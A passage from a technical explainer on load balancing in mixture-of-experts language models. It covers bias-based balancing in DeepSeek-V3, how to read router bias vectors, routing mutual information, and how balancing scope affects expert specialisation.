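The size of the step doesn't depend on the size of the error, so an expert with 1 per cent too many tokens gets the same correction as one with ten times its share. The counts come from completed batches. If the current sequence's counts affected its own routing, later tokens could influence which experts process earlier tokens, which would leak information about the text the model has to predict.

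Suppose a token has one place left among its k experts, and expert A scores 0.60 while expert B scores 0.55. If A receives too many tokens in every batch and B too few, then with u = 0.001, A's bias falls by 0.001 per step and B's rises by 0.001. The gap of 0.05 shrinks by 0.002 per step, so the two experts tie after 25 steps. After 26, their scores plus biases are 0.574 and 0.576, and the token goes to B. If only A's bias moved, closing the gap would take 50 steps.

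This assumes that the router's scores stay fixed, which they don't in training, but it gives an idea of the speed. Sigmoid scores lie between 0 and 1, so if the imbalance is steady, the bias updates could overcome even the largest possible preference in about 500 steps. Tokens that only slightly preferred A switch first. Wang and colleagues trained their smaller models for 40,000 steps.

When B is selected for the token, its output weight still comes from its original score of 0.55. The method therefore balances token counts but does not directly balance gate mass. An expert selected for many tokens only because of a high bias will tend to have low original scores on them, so it could have a normal load but contribute relatively little to the layer's output.

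Wang and colleagues tried several step sizes. A step of 0.0001 corrected the load too slowly early in training, and 0.01 made the biases fluctuate later on. They also tried steps proportional to the error, which lowered MaxVio slightly, from 0.044 to between 0.028 and 0.040, but didn't improve prediction. They kept the fixed step of 0.001.

### "Loss-free" does not mean unconstrained

The original experiments compared bias balancing with a balancing loss in models with 64 routed experts and k = 6. MaxVio here covers a whole validation set and is an average over layers:

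| Model | MaxVio, loss | MaxVio, bias | Perplexity, loss | Perplexity, bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters, sigmoid | 0.72 | 0.04 | 9.56 | 9.50 |
| 3 billion parameters, sigmoid | 0.52 | 0.04 | 7.97 | 7.92 |
| 1 billion parameters, softmax | 0.94 | 0.03 | 9.604 | 9.599 |

The softmax model needed the proportional step because, in a softmax, the gap between two experts' scores also depends on every other expert's score.

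With biases in place of the auxiliary loss, prediction improved slightly and the load became far more even. An even split would give each expert 9.4 per cent of tokens. In the smaller sigmoid model, the busiest expert in a typical layer processed about 16 per cent with the loss and just under 10 per cent with the biases.

In "auxiliary-loss-free" training, developers still balance the load, but they do it by adjusting each expert's bias instead of adding a balancing loss. With a balancing loss, some imbalance can survive if it helps prediction enough. The bias update includes no such trade-off. It keeps lowering an expert's bias as long as the expert receives too many tokens, however useful the expert is for those tokens. An auditor can therefore infer even less about the router's preferences from an even overall load in one of these models than in a model trained with a balancing loss.

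How the two methods compare depends on the strength of the auxiliary loss, though. Wang and colleagues used a coefficient of 0.001 as a compromise, since larger values balanced the load better but made prediction worse. Han and Zhong (2026), in *A Theoretical Framework for Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing of Sparse Mixture-of-Experts*, trained similar 1-billion-parameter models on a small Wikipedia dataset and searched over settings. Their models trained with the auxiliary loss predicted best at a coefficient of 1, a thousand times the value Wang and colleagues used. At that setting, the auxiliary loss balanced the load better than the biases did, with an average deviation from the target load of 0.074 against 0.089. Prediction was worse, with a validation loss of 3.69 against 3.65.

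### DeepSeek-V3 and its successors

The best-known use of the method is in DeepSeek-V3. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the developers counted load over the whole batch at each step and used u = 0.001 for the first 14.3 trillion training tokens. They then set u to zero for the last 500 billion, which froze the biases for roughly 8,000 steps while the router and experts continued to train.

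DeepSeek-V3 also kept a balancing loss, and Li points out that descriptions of the model as having none are inaccurate. The loss has the Switch form but applies to each sequence separately, and its coefficient is 0.0001, a hundredth of the value Fedus and colleagues chose. The developers wanted it only to prevent extreme imbalance within a single sequence.

Even a weak loss matters for interpretation because it changes the router's scores. In the published formula, the loss's counts come from the top k experts by original score, without the biases. An auditor can subtract the biases from the totals used to select experts, but can't remove the loss's effect on the scores.

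DeepSeek-V3's developers also constrained routing by spreading each layer's experts over eight groups of processors, called nodes, and letting each token use experts on at most four. For each token, the layer adds up the highest expert scores on each node and picks the nodes with the largest totals. Two experts may therefore often process the same tokens partly because they share a node, and an auditor could mistake this for a relationship between what they compute.

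The developers tested bias balancing by training two pairs of models, one pair with about 16 billion parameters each and the other with about 229 billion. In each pair, one model used balancing losses and the other replaced them all with biases. The bias-balanced model did better on nine of ten benchmarks at the smaller size and eight of ten at the larger. Further experiments suggest that much of this advantage comes from balancing over batches instead of single sequences, and a loss can also balance over batches.

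*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) again combines biases with a slight sequence-level loss, but replaces the sigmoid with the square root of a softplus, which has no upper limit. A bias of −0.05 therefore doesn't mean the same thing in DeepSeek-V4 as in DeepSeek-V3. In the first few layers, a fixed hash function assigns each token to experts by its token ID, with no learned routing. Load in those layers reflects how common the tokens are, so an auditor should analyse those layers separately.

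Beam's developers trained that large model with a sequence-level coefficient of 0.0005, five times DeepSeek-V3's, to keep the load more even on data unlike the pretraining text. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) also describes shrinking the bias step gradually from 0.001 to zero after a warm-up, because the developers believed that constant steps do harm once routing has largely settled.

### What the theory guarantees

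Han and Zhong explain why such a simple update can work. They start from the problem of assigning k experts to every token and the same number of tokens to every expert, while making the total of the chosen scores as high as possible. Lowering a crowded expert's bias moves the tokens that lose the least score by switching to other experts. A standard solver would adjust the biases many times until every expert had its share of tokens. Doing that in every layer for every batch would take too much computation during training, so bias balancing makes only one adjustment per batch.

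Their first result is that, with E experts, every expert's load ends up within E − 1 tokens of the target and stays there, provided that the scores never change, there are no ties, and the step is small enough. In their experiments, a batch had 262,144 tokens and the target was 24,576 tokens per expert, so with 64 experts the allowed error would be 63 tokens, or about 0.3 per cent of the target.

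"Small enough" means that the step u must be less than half the smallest difference between any two tokens' score gaps, for every pair of experts. With 262,144 gaps between −1 and 1, at least two must be within 0.000008 of each other, so u would have to be below 0.000004. The usual step of 0.001 is more than 250 times too large. For real models, the result is better read as an explanation of why loads move toward the target than as a guarantee of how close they get.

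The second result lets the scores vary. It assumes that each expert's scores are independent random draws from a distribution that stays the same throughout training, and that the step size shrinks as u/n at training step n. The accumulated shortfall compared with the best fixed set of biases then grows only logarithmically with the number of training steps, so the average shortfall per step approaches zero. Han and Zhong acknowledge that independence is a simplification, since tokens in the same text influence each other, but they found that the score distributions stayed fairly stable in their 1-billion-parameter models. DeepSeek-V3 used a fixed step size, which the proof does not cover.

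### When there are many experts

Li, Rothermel and colleagues (2026) found in *Slicing and Dicing* that the mechanism can make balance much worse. They ran more than 2,000 pretraining experiments with up to 1,024 experts per layer. In the balancing comparison, they combined a loss coefficient of 0.01 or 0.0001 with either no bias updates or updates with a step of 0.001. They measured imbalance as the busiest expert's load divided by the mean, averaged over the last 50 training steps.

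When bias updates were on, imbalance rose drastically with the number of experts. With up to 128 experts, no setting clearly gave the best predictions, but with more than 128, the biases made predictions worse. Li, Rothermel and colleagues suggest that a bias update step of 0.001 may be too large for so many experts.

Some arithmetic supports this. They describe the bias as an adjustment to each expert's routing probability, and their models loosely follow OLMoE, which has a softmax router. With 1,024 experts, the average softmax probability is about 0.001, the same size as a single bias step. The chosen experts score above average, but a few steps could still outweigh most of what the router has learned about a token. Sigmoid scores don't have to sum to one, so they need not shrink as experts are added.

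The runs were also short, lasting roughly 1,000 to 5,700 steps at about 20 training tokens per active parameter and a million tokens per batch. Wang and colleagues trained their smaller models for 40,000 steps. Longer training might have corrected some of the imbalance.

Jin, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *ID Balancing*, provide a useful comparison. They trained models with 768 experts and sigmoid scores for 30,000 steps, also with u = 0.001. The loads below are averages over layers for the last 1,000 steps, except for the peak, which is the worst value in any layer at any step:

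| Setting | Late MaxVio | Peak MaxVio | Least-used expert's load, late (share of mean) |
|---|---|---|---|
| k = 10, loss | 0.69 | 16 | 64% |
| k = 10, bias | 0.44 | 69 | 45% |
| k = 3, loss | 1.48 | 71 | 45% |
| k = 3, bias | 0.73 | 211 | 25% |

A large number of experts doesn't by itself make bias balancing fail. Bias balancing left the busiest expert less overloaded at the end of training than the auxiliary loss did, but it allowed much higher peaks during training. With k = 3, a MaxVio of 211 means that one expert received about 83 per cent of the tokens in a batch, and a fixed bias step of 0.001 corrects that slowly.

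The biases also did worse for little-used experts. In several layers of the k = 3 model, the least-used expert received almost no tokens even late in training, an imbalance that MaxVio doesn't capture.

The evidence for close balance is therefore strongest for long runs with sigmoid scores and 64 experts. With several hundred experts, how even the load is depends on the step size, the score function and the length of training, so an auditor should measure the load instead of inferring it from the method's name.

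### What the bias vector records

The effect of a balancing loss ends up in the router's weights, mixed with everything the router learned from predicting text. The biases remain separate, and the trained model includes them because it needs them to select experts. Jin, Qiu and colleagues point out that with a fixed step, each bias is a running sum:

$$b_i = u \times (\text{batches with too few tokens} - \text{batches with too many})$$

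With u = 0.001, a bias of −0.05 means that the expert had too many tokens in 50 more batches than it had too few. The bias vector therefore shows how strongly training pushed selection toward or away from each expert.

Raw bias values can mislead because adding the same number to every bias leaves the selection unchanged. The fixed-step rule lets the average bias drift. If one expert has far too many tokens and three have slightly too few, one bias falls and three rise by the same amount, so the average goes up. Suppose four experts end with biases of 0.30, 0.32, 0.34 and 0.20. All are positive, but subtracting their mean of 0.29 gives 0.01, 0.03, 0.05 and −0.09, which shows that training held back the fourth expert. An auditor should always subtract the layer's mean before interpreting the biases.

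The update rule matters too, since developers have tried several:

| Update rule | Example | What the final bias contains |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed step | DeepSeek-V3 | Net count of batches with too few or too many tokens |
| Fixed step that shrinks over time | Beam | The same count, with early batches weighted more |
| Step proportional to the error | ID Balancing | Accumulated size of the errors, plus extra corrections when they grew |
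| New value computed from each batch | Kimi K3 | The correction suggested by the latest batch |

Some developers also limit how large a bias can get. *Learning Sparse Latent Predictive Foundation Model for Multimodal Neuroimaging* (2026), which describes a model for brain scans, reports that the original rule didn't keep the load well balanced. Its replacement uses proportional steps, subtracts the mean and clips each bias at a maximum size. A bias at the limit is therefore only a lower bound on the correction that training would have made without clipping.

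A strongly negative centred bias suggests that the router tends to score the expert highly, and that the expert would receive more than its share of tokens if selection used the original scores alone. To judge whether a bias is strong, the auditor can compare it with the score gaps around the selection cutoff. A bias of −0.09 changes many selections if the last expert chosen typically outscores the next one by 0.01, but few if the typical gap is 0.3.

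However, the expert may not be especially good. Its scores might be 0.09 too high on every token for no useful reason. A bias of −0.09 would cancel this excess exactly, so the expert would process the same tokens as it would with neither. The bias alone is not enough to tell this expert from one that helps with a wide range of text.

The bias also doesn't prove what the model would have learned without balancing, because it affected training from the first few batches. Each token it diverted from a popular expert trained another expert, which may then have become better at similar tokens. Without the biases, the popular expert might have become dominant, or a different one might have taken an early lead and kept it through the feedback loop that Shazeer and colleagues described. Rerunning the routing without the biases doesn't settle this, since the router and experts were still trained with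 balancing.

A bias near zero is also ambiguous. If an expert receives too many tokens for 5,000 batches and too few for the next 5,000, its bias returns to its starting value, even though training adjusted it at every step to change how often the expert was selected.

The biases can also go out of date. Jin, Qiu and colleagues froze them while continuing to pretrain two larger models. MaxVio reached 2.2 to 2.5 in the model with 256 experts and k = 8, and stayed between 6 and 7 in the model with 768 experts and k = 10. Continuing to update the biases in very small steps lowered it to about 1 and 1.4, respectively, with almost no effect on prediction. If developers froze the biases before the last stages of training, an auditor may find a clearly uneven load, and the biases will be corrections for an earlier version of the router.

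Finally, each expert has a single bias for all tokens, so the bias vector contains no information about which tokens an expert prefers. As with the balancing loss, an expert that received all the code tokens and no others would need no correction if its total load equaled the average, so its bias could stay at zero throughout training.

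## Even overall load and uneven load within a domain

Since an expert can receive only code and still have an average load, one inference that load tables invite is unsafe:

1. The overall load is even.
2. If the experts were specialised, the overall load would be uneven.
3. Therefore the experts are not specialised.

The reasoning is valid, and an auditor can confirm statement 1 by counting, but statement 2 does not always hold. Specialised experts can have equal loads, because two experts can split a common subject and one expert can handle several rare ones. Statement 2 does hold for the arrangement people tend to picture, with exactly one expert per subject, because subjects are rarely equally common. Hou and Yurtsever give a similar argument for expecting balance and specialisation to conflict.

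*Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* (2025) notes that researchers have traditionally discussed specialisation in terms of load balance across all inputs. It argues that this misses the ordinary sense of specialisation, in which an expert works only when its subject comes up. In a toy model with ten experts, each expert's usage averaged about 10 per cent across all inputs but rose sharply when the expert's own feature was present.

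The general reason is that overall load is an average. If $w_d$ is domain d's share of all assignments and $f_{i|d}$ is expert i's load within that domain, then

$$f_i = \sum_d w_d\, f_{i|d}$$

Overall load is even when each of these averages equals 1/E, but an expert's load can still differ between domains. With 64 experts and seven domains, the loads within domains contain 7 × 63 = 441 independent numbers. Even overall load imposes 63 constraints, which leaves 378 undetermined.

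### Three models with the same load table

Suppose a layer has four experts and k = 1, and the audit corpus is half code and half prose. Its tokens are names, numbers, punctuation and ordinary words, and each type makes up a quarter of the code and a quarter of the prose.

- **Model A** spreads every type of token evenly over all four experts, in code and prose alike.
- **Model B** sends code to experts 1 and 2 and prose to experts 3 and 4, and splits each type evenly between the two.
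- **Model C** sends names to expert 1, numbers to expert 2, punctuation to expert 3 and ordinary words to expert 4, in code and prose alike.

Every expert in all three models has an overall load of 25 per cent, so no statistic based on overall load can distinguish the models. MaxVio is 0 and load entropy is 2 bits in each. Counting code and prose separately identifies Model B, whose loads are 50, 50, 0 and 0 per cent on code and 0, 0, 50 and 50 per cent on prose. It doesn't separate Model C from Model A, because every expert in both models has a load of 25 per cent in each domain.

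### Routing mutual information

Routing mutual information summarises these differences in one number. Pick one assignment at random, and let X be its expert and D its domain. The mutual information between them is

$$I(X;D) = \sum_{x,d} p(x,d)\, \log_2 \frac{p(x,d)}{p(x)\,p(d)}$$

If expert and domain are unrelated, p(x,d) equals p(x)p(d), every logarithm is zero, and so is the sum. Otherwise it is positive.

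Since p(x,d) = p(d)p(x|d), the fraction simplifies to p(x|d)/p(x). The logarithm of a ratio is a difference of logarithms, so the sum splits into two entropies:

$$I(X;D) = \underbrace{-\sum_x p(x)\log_2 p(x)}_{H(X)} \;-\; \underbrace{\Big(-\sum_d p(d)\sum_x p(x|d)\log_2 p(x|d)\Big)}_{H(X|D)}$$

H(X) is the load entropy from an ordinary load table. H(X|D) is the average load entropy within domains, weighted by each domain's share of the corpus. In Model B, H(X) is 2 bits. Assignments within each domain split evenly between two experts, so H(X|D) is 1 bit and the mutual information is 2 − 1 = 1 bit. In Models A and C, the load within each domain is as even as the overall load, so the mutual information is 2 − 2 = 0 bits.

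The same formula works with token type in place of domain. In Model C, the type determines the expert, so the conditional entropy is zero and the mutual information is 2 bits.

| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Load on code (%) | 25/25/25/25 | 50/50/0/0 | 25/25/25/25 |
| Load on prose (%) | 25/25/25/25 | 0/0/50/50 | 25/25/25/25 |
| Overall load (%) | 25/25/25/25 | 25/25/25/25 | 25/25/25/25 |
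| Information about domain | 0 bits | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Information about token type | 0 bits | 0 bits | 2 bits |

The formula also shows that an even overall load does not in itself lower the mutual information. An even load puts H(X) at its maximum, $\log_2 E$, which allows the largest possible difference H(X) − H(X|D). Extreme unevenness rules out routing specialisation. If every token goes to expert 1, H(X) is zero and so is the mutual information. Hou and Yurtsever checked for such a collapse when they compared models by mutual information. The load entropy in all of their models was within 3 per cent of its maximum, so collapse couldn't explain the low values.

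Mutual information can't exceed the entropy of the labels, H(D), which is 1 bit for two equally common domains and 2 bits for four equally common token types. Dividing by H(D) therefore gives a fairer comparison. Model B's routing by domain and Model C's routing by type then both score 100 per cent.

The number of experts per token, k, also limits the mutual information. When k is greater than 1, the calculation treats each of a token's k assignments separately. An expert can't receive the same token twice, so its share of the load within a domain is at most 1/k. This makes H(X|D) at least $\log_2 k$ and the mutual information at most $\log_2(E/k)$. For OLMoE, with 64 experts and k = 8, the limit is 3 bits. A single assignment also carries less information about the domain than the full set of eight, so the full set may be informative even when the calculated value is low.

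### The result depends on the labels

Model C's routing is completely orderly, but an auditor with only domain labels would measure zero bits and might conclude that the model is like Model A. A result of zero rules out only a dependence on the labels used in the calculation. Even Model A might route tokens by a property that neither set of labels records, such as their position in a sentence.

Trained models seem to have experts like Model C's. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) describes experts with narrow structural functions, such as closing brackets in LaTeX. Such an expert may process tokens from texts on any subject and so score low on routing specialisation, yet it consistently raises the probability of particular output tokens. Experts in OLMoE's later layers looked far more specialised under fine-grained categories than under about ten broad ones. Finer categories can also raise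 these scores by chance, so auditors need a baseline from shuffled labels.

### Even load and specialised routing in trained models

*Mixture-of-Experts Models in Vision* (2026) reports a pattern close to Model B's. With a balancing term in training, the router's mean probabilities became nearly equal across experts. But when the researchers separated the images by class, most experts were strongly associated with one or two classes, while one or two experts contributed more broadly. Mean probabilities can differ from token counts, but the averaging works the same way for both.

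Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested this in a large language model. Their paper, *Let's Scale Step by Step*, is mainly about choosing learning rates without expensive trial runs, and they used their method to train a model with 155 billion parameters and 128 experts per layer. They balanced load with biases and a sequence-level loss. MaxVio was fairly low, so they wondered whether the routing had become too even.

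They ran 200 prompts from each of several benchmarks through the model, or all 164 for one smaller coding benchmark. They added the reference solutions to the coding prompts so that the tokens would include code. The domains were English, mathematics, code, Korean, Japanese, Vietnamese and Chinese. In each layer, they calculated MaxVio over all the prompts together, and also the mutual information between expert and domain divided by H(D). They also measured the average Jensen–Shannon divergence between pairs of domains, which is zero when two domains use the experts identically and reaches its maximum when they share no experts.

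MaxVio stayed fairly stable through most layers, apart from a local rise in the shallow-to-middle layers, while mutual information and divergence both increased with depth and peaked in the final layers. An auditor who read MaxVio as an inverse measure of specialisation would have expected most layers to be about equally specialised.

In the separate results for each domain, code had its own pattern of expert use in the early layers, while the non-English languages stayed close to the overall pattern until the final layers and then diverged sharply. Languages differ in their tokens as well as in subject matter, so some of this may be specialisation by token type, as in Model C.

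Kim and colleagues weighted each domain equally when they calculated mutual information, so that domains with more text would not dominate, but MaxVio came from the pooled tokens. The two measures therefore describe slightly different mixes of text, which complicates the comparison. This could affect the level of MaxVio, but it seems unlikely to explain why mutual information rose with depth, since the prompts were the same in every layer.

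Some researchers train for balance and specialisation with separate losses. Hu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Intra- and Cross-Layer Regularization Losses for MoE Expert Specialization*, observe that balancing methods mainly control each expert's load. They kept the usual balancing loss and added two more, one of which penalises experts for responding to the same token in similar ways. Prediction improved at all three model sizes they tested, and the new losses did not destabilise the load. If specialisation required uneven loads, the new losses should have conflicted with the balancing loss.

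### How the audit corpus creates or hides imbalance

The weights $w_d$ in the formula for overall load come from the audit corpus. Changing the corpus can therefore change the load table even if the model doesn't change. If the corpus is 80 per cent code, experts 1 and 2 in Model B, which split the code, get 40 per cent of the assignments each, while experts 3 and 4 get 10 per cent each.

| Share of code in corpus | Model B's load (%) | MaxVio | Information about domain | Divided by H(D) |
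|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25/25/25/25 | 0 | 1 bit | 100% |
| 80% | 40/40/10/10 | 0.60 | 0.72 bits | 100% |
| 100% | 50/50/0/0 | 1.00 | 0 bits | undefined |

On a corpus of pure code, half of the experts look dead. The raw mutual information also falls when the corpus is lopsided, even though the router follows the same rule, because there is less uncertainty about the domain to begin with. Dividing by H(D) removes this effect here but may not remove all of it in less clear-cut cases, so giving every domain equal weight is safer.

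Models A and C keep a load of 25 per cent per expert on all three corpora. An auditor can learn more by comparing load tables from two corpora with different mixes of domains than from either table alone. If the tables differ by more than sampling error, either the loads differ between domains or the loads within domains changed between the two corpora.

*Relax Within, Balance Across* measures the effect in a vision-language model, in which text tokens and image patches share the same experts. The researchers split each of the 36 feed-forward layers of a 4-billion-parameter model into four experts, with k = 2. They fine-tuned the model with a balancing loss that pooled image and text tokens, then ran the same 466 requests through it at five image resolutions. Higher resolution produces more image tokens, so the image share rose from 49 to 89 per cent. The model's parameters stayed fixed,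 but the coefficient of variation, combined across layers, rose from 0.069 to 0.351.

Experts that received more image tokens tended to receive fewer text tokens, with a correlation of −0.95 between the two loads. When 80 per cent of the tokens came from images, the coefficient of variation of expert load averaged 0.45 for each modality alone but 0.27 for the two together, because each modality partly filled the experts that the other left idle.

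The cancellation was most complete at an image share of about 50 per cent, close to the researchers' estimate of 54 to 55 per cent for the training mix. Pooled balancing makes such a match likely because the loss penalises uneven overall load on the training mix. An auditor who used a corpus resembling the training data would therefore have seen the model's overall load near its most even.

If the loads within each domain stay fixed, the effect of the mix follows a simple formula. With a for one domain's share of the tokens and $a^*$ for the share at which the load is most even,

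$$\mathrm{CV}^2(a) = \mathrm{CV}^2(a^*) + \kappa\,(a - a^*)^2$$

Here κ is E times the squared distance between the two domains' loads, averaged over layers. In Model B the loads differ by 0.5 for each of the four experts, so the squared distance is 1 and κ is 4. At 80 per cent code, the coefficient of variation is √(4 × 0.3²) = 0.60, which matches a direct calculation from loads of 40/40/10/10. In the vision-language model, κ was 0.82, and the formula predicted 0.356 at the highest resolution, where the measured value was 0.351.

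An auditor can reweight within-domain loads to estimate the table for another mix, but only if the new text or images resemble the old. In an 8-billion-parameter model, cutting each image into as many as twelve tiles should have raised the coefficient of variation to 0.307, but the measured value was 0.087 because tiling also changed which experts the image tokens went to.

The researchers made these models by splitting ordinary networks into experts. They also examined two released models that already had experts. In Qwen3-VL-30B, which has 128 experts per layer and k = 8, the coefficient of variation was 0.82 for images, 1.05 for text and 0.63 for the mixture. Here the image and text preferences were nearly unrelated rather than opposite. Averaging unrelated patterns also evens out the load, though less than averaging opposite ones, so an overall table can understate specialisation even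 when the preferences don't fully cancel.

Frozen biases can also become outdated when the data mix changes. Kim and colleagues followed their main training with a second stage on a smaller, higher-quality dataset. With the biases frozen at their first-stage values, the load was less even than with all biases set to zero.

### What even load rules out for rare domains

An even overall load does rule out some kinds of specialisation. Suppose prose makes up only 10 per cent of the corpus and each of four experts has to take 25 per cent of the assignments. No expert can then work on prose alone. Even if one expert received every prose token, the other 15 percentage points would have to come from code, so that expert's purity for prose (the share of its tokens that are prose) could be at most 10/25 = 40 per cent.

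With k = 1, a domain with share w can make up at most wE of an expert's tokens, or all of them if wE is 1 or more. Adding experts therefore relaxes the limit, because each one needs fewer tokens. The last column below gives the highest mutual information that even load allows for a corpus of 10 per cent prose and 90 per cent code, as a share of H(D):

| Experts (k = 1) | Each expert's load | Highest possible prose share in one expert | Highest possible information |
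|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 25% | 40% | 48% |
| 16 | 6.25% | 100% | 87% |
| 64 | 1.56% | 100% | 97% |

With 16 experts, prose fills one expert and 60 per cent of another. With 64, it fills six and 40 per cent of a seventh. The remaining loss comes from the one expert that receives tokens from both domains.

Using more, smaller experts allows higher purity only if k grows more slowly than the number of experts. Each token goes to k different experts, so a domain with a share w of the tokens can give one expert at most w/k of all assignments. Under even load, each of the E experts receives 1/E of the assignments, so an expert's purity, the share of its load that comes from the domain, is at most wE/k. OLMoE, with 64 experts and k = 8, has the same limit as a layer with eight experts and k = 1, so a domain with 10 per cent of the tokens can make up at most 80 per cent of any expert's load. In DeepSeek-V3,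 with 256 experts and k = 8, a domain needs only about 3.1 per cent of the tokens to make up an expert's entire load.

Falke, Anastassacos and colleagues (2026) designed the experiment in *MoE Routing Testbed* to avoid this limit. They trained small models with 32 experts and k = 4 on Wikipedia text in eight languages. Each language made up an eighth of the data, exactly enough to fill four experts, so the experts could specialise completely and still carry equal load. Their measure of specialisation, routing purity, is the largest share of an expert's tokens that comes from one language, averaged over the experts. They calculate it only for tokens that a classifier can confidently link to a language, since digits and punctuation appear in all eight languages.

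Purity is also easier to interpret when the corpus has equal shares of each domain. Model A's routing ignores the domain, so every expert receives the same mix as the corpus. Its purity is therefore 50 per cent on a corpus that is half code and 80 per cent on one that is 80 per cent code. An auditor who reports purity for ordinary text should also report the corpus mix.

These limits describe the best arrangement that even load allows, and training may not find it. *Provably Learning Mixtures of Linear Experts* reports that, in the experiments with linear experts, encouraging uniform use could make training succeed less often within a fixed budget. This happened even when the true components were equally common, so rare components can't be the whole explanation.

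An expert with low purity may also still be specialised. If the expert that handles prose fills its spare capacity with comments from code, it may be doing the same kind of work on tokens from both domains. An expert can also divide work internally. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026) searches mixed experts for neurons that its selection method links to exactly one domain. On average, 13 to 23 per cent of experts held 66 to 83 per cent of a domain's exclusive neurons. Experts with a higher concentration of these neurons also tended to receive relatively more of that domain's tokens, with median rank correlations of 0.37 to 0.67. Loads within domains therefore reflect some of this internal division, but far from all of it.

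### In what sense balancing is a confound

In statistics, a confounder is a factor that influences both of the variables a researcher is trying to relate. Balancing may be a confounder here because it evens out the overall load by design and may also change how the experts specialise. How much it affects specialisation depends on the data and the balancing method.

Hou and Yurtsever measured both influences in OLMoE. They continued training the released model for 16,500 steps on a mixed corpus and then for another 16,500 on code alone, using several balancing methods. After each stage they measured routing mutual information on equal amounts of text from seven domains, including code. MaxVio covers only the kind of text in the current training stage. The values for information are in nats, with a maximum of about 1.95:

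| Balancing in continued training | MaxVio, mixed corpus | Information after mixed corpus | MaxVio, code | Information after code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.91 | 0.146 | 5.71 | 0.143 |
| Balancing loss | 0.88 | 0.135 | 4.42 | 0.114 |
| Bias, fixed step | 0.34 | 0.145 | 0.51 | 0.077 |
| Bias, proportional step | 0.07 | 0.145 | 0.11 | 0.077 |
| Bias, proportional step, then set to zero | 0.88 | 0.147 | 4.62 | 0.125 |

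On the mixed corpus, biases with proportional steps removed almost all of the load imbalance but hardly changed the mutual information, so routing remained almost as specialised by domain as before. The balancing loss lowered the mutual information slightly, even though it barely improved the load balance.

On code alone, the same biases cut the mutual information by nearly half. When all the text comes from one domain, no other domain can offset its uneven load, so balancing the overall load also evens out the load within that domain. If Model B's developers continued training it on code with strong balancing, code would spread evenly across all four experts, while prose might stay on experts 3 and 4. On the original half-and-half corpus, the mutual information would then fall from 1 bit to 0.31 bits, and the load would become 12.5, 12.5, 37.5 and 37.5 per cent. Balancing over single sequences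 can have a similar effect, because a sequence usually comes from one domain.

Setting the biases to zero after training recovered about three-quarters of the lost information, so most of the loss came from the biases overriding the router's scores. The rest came from the way training with the biases had shaped the weights. Perplexity also fell, by 1.8 per cent on code and 2.2 per cent on the mixed corpus, which suggests that the experts selected without the biases suited the tokens better.

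All of these models started from OLMoE's released checkpoint, so even the version without balancing in continued training had a balancing loss in pretraining.

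## How balancing scope and strength affect specialisation

Balancing losses and bias updates both use counts of the tokens each expert received. The balancing scope is the set of tokens counted. It can be a single sequence, a micro-batch (the few sequences that one device processes in one pass) or the global batch (all the sequences that the model processes between two parameter updates). Different scopes can leave two trained models with the same overall load but very different loads within domains.

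### Why even load in every sequence removes domain specialisation

In Model B from the previous section, experts 1 and 2 split the code and experts 3 and 4 split the prose. Suppose the router's probabilities average 0.45, 0.45, 0.05 and 0.05 on code, and the reverse on prose. On a batch that is half code and half prose, every expert's load is 25 per cent. The Switch loss, before multiplying by α, is then 1 and doesn't push the router in any direction.

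Now suppose the software calculates the loss for each sequence separately and averages the results. A code sequence has loads of 50, 50, 0 and 0 per cent, so its loss is 4 × (0.5 × 0.45 + 0.5 × 0.45) = 1.80. Training lowers the code tokens' scores for experts 1 and 2 and raises their scores for experts 3 and 4. Prose sequences have the same loss, and training does the opposite to the prose tokens' scores. Each token goes to the same expert in both calculations, but only the per-sequence loss penalises separating code from prose.

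If every sequence comes from one domain and every sequence has an even load, then each expert receives 1/E of the assignments in each domain:

$$f_{i|d} = \frac{1}{E} \quad \text{for every expert } i \text{ and domain } d$$

The routing mutual information between expert and domain is then zero. When a batch has the same domain mix as the corpus, balance over the batch requires only that the weighted average $\sum_d w_d f_{i|d}$ equal 1/E. In the earlier example of 64 experts and seven domains, batch balance fixes 63 of the 441 independent numbers in the domain loads, while sequence balance fixes all 441.

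A per-sequence loss doesn't remove every kind of specialisation. Model C sends names, numbers, punctuation and ordinary words to different experts, and each type makes up a quarter of both the code and the prose. A typical sequence therefore has an even load, and the loss has little to correct. Qiu suggests that narrow scopes partly explain why researchers have found routing patterns by token but not by domain in models such as Mixtral.

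Between one sequence and a large batch, the pressure on Model B falls gradually. A scope of n randomly drawn sequences is rarely exactly half code, and whatever mix it has makes the load somewhat uneven. The average excess of the loss over 1 works out as 0.80/n:

| Sequences in scope | Average excess loss for Model B |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 |
| 4 | 0.20 |
| 32 | 0.025 |
| 128 | 0.006 |
| 512 | 0.002 |

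Most of the pressure is gone once the balancing scope reaches 32 sequences, so widening it further should have less and less effect. A corpus with many small domains would need a wider scope than this two-domain example.

The number of sequences can overstate how mixed the scope is. According to Qiu, developers often fill a micro-batch with text from a single domain to control the data mix, and four sequences of code are no more varied than one. A single sequence can also mix domains, because developers pack several short documents into it. Falke and colleagues calculate that a sequence of 8,192 tokens holds about five documents of average length from Dolma3, a public training corpus. Even if all five came from different domains, they would be far less varied than a batch of hundreds of sequences.

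Developers may not have chosen a narrow scope deliberately. Megatron-Core, DeepSpeed-MoE and other widely used training frameworks calculated the balancing loss separately on each device when Qiu examined them. An auditor who knows only that a model had a balancing-loss coefficient of 0.01 therefore can't tell whether the loss worked against domain specialisation. The auditor could find out from the training code and the number of sequences per device.

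### Widening the scope from 4 sequences to 512

Qiu's team trained models that differed in balancing scope. The smallest had 3.4 billion parameters, with 64 routed experts per layer and k = 4. Two larger ones, with 15 and 43 billion parameters, had 160 routed experts per layer and the same k. No model dropped tokens, so capacity limits did not affect the comparison.

Widening the scope took little extra communication, because the devices exchange only their counts, one number per expert in each layer. Each device can keep its own mean probabilities for the Switch loss as long as it uses the pooled counts. If there are too few devices to process a global batch at once, the software can process it in several passes, keep a running total of the counts, and reset the total after each parameter update.

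| Model and training tokens | Method | Narrow scope: perplexity | Wide scope: perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.4 billion, 120 billion tokens | Loss | 4 sequences: 8.167 | 512 sequences: 8.038 |
| 3.4 billion, 120 billion tokens | Biases | 4 sequences: 8.521 | 512 sequences: 8.080 |
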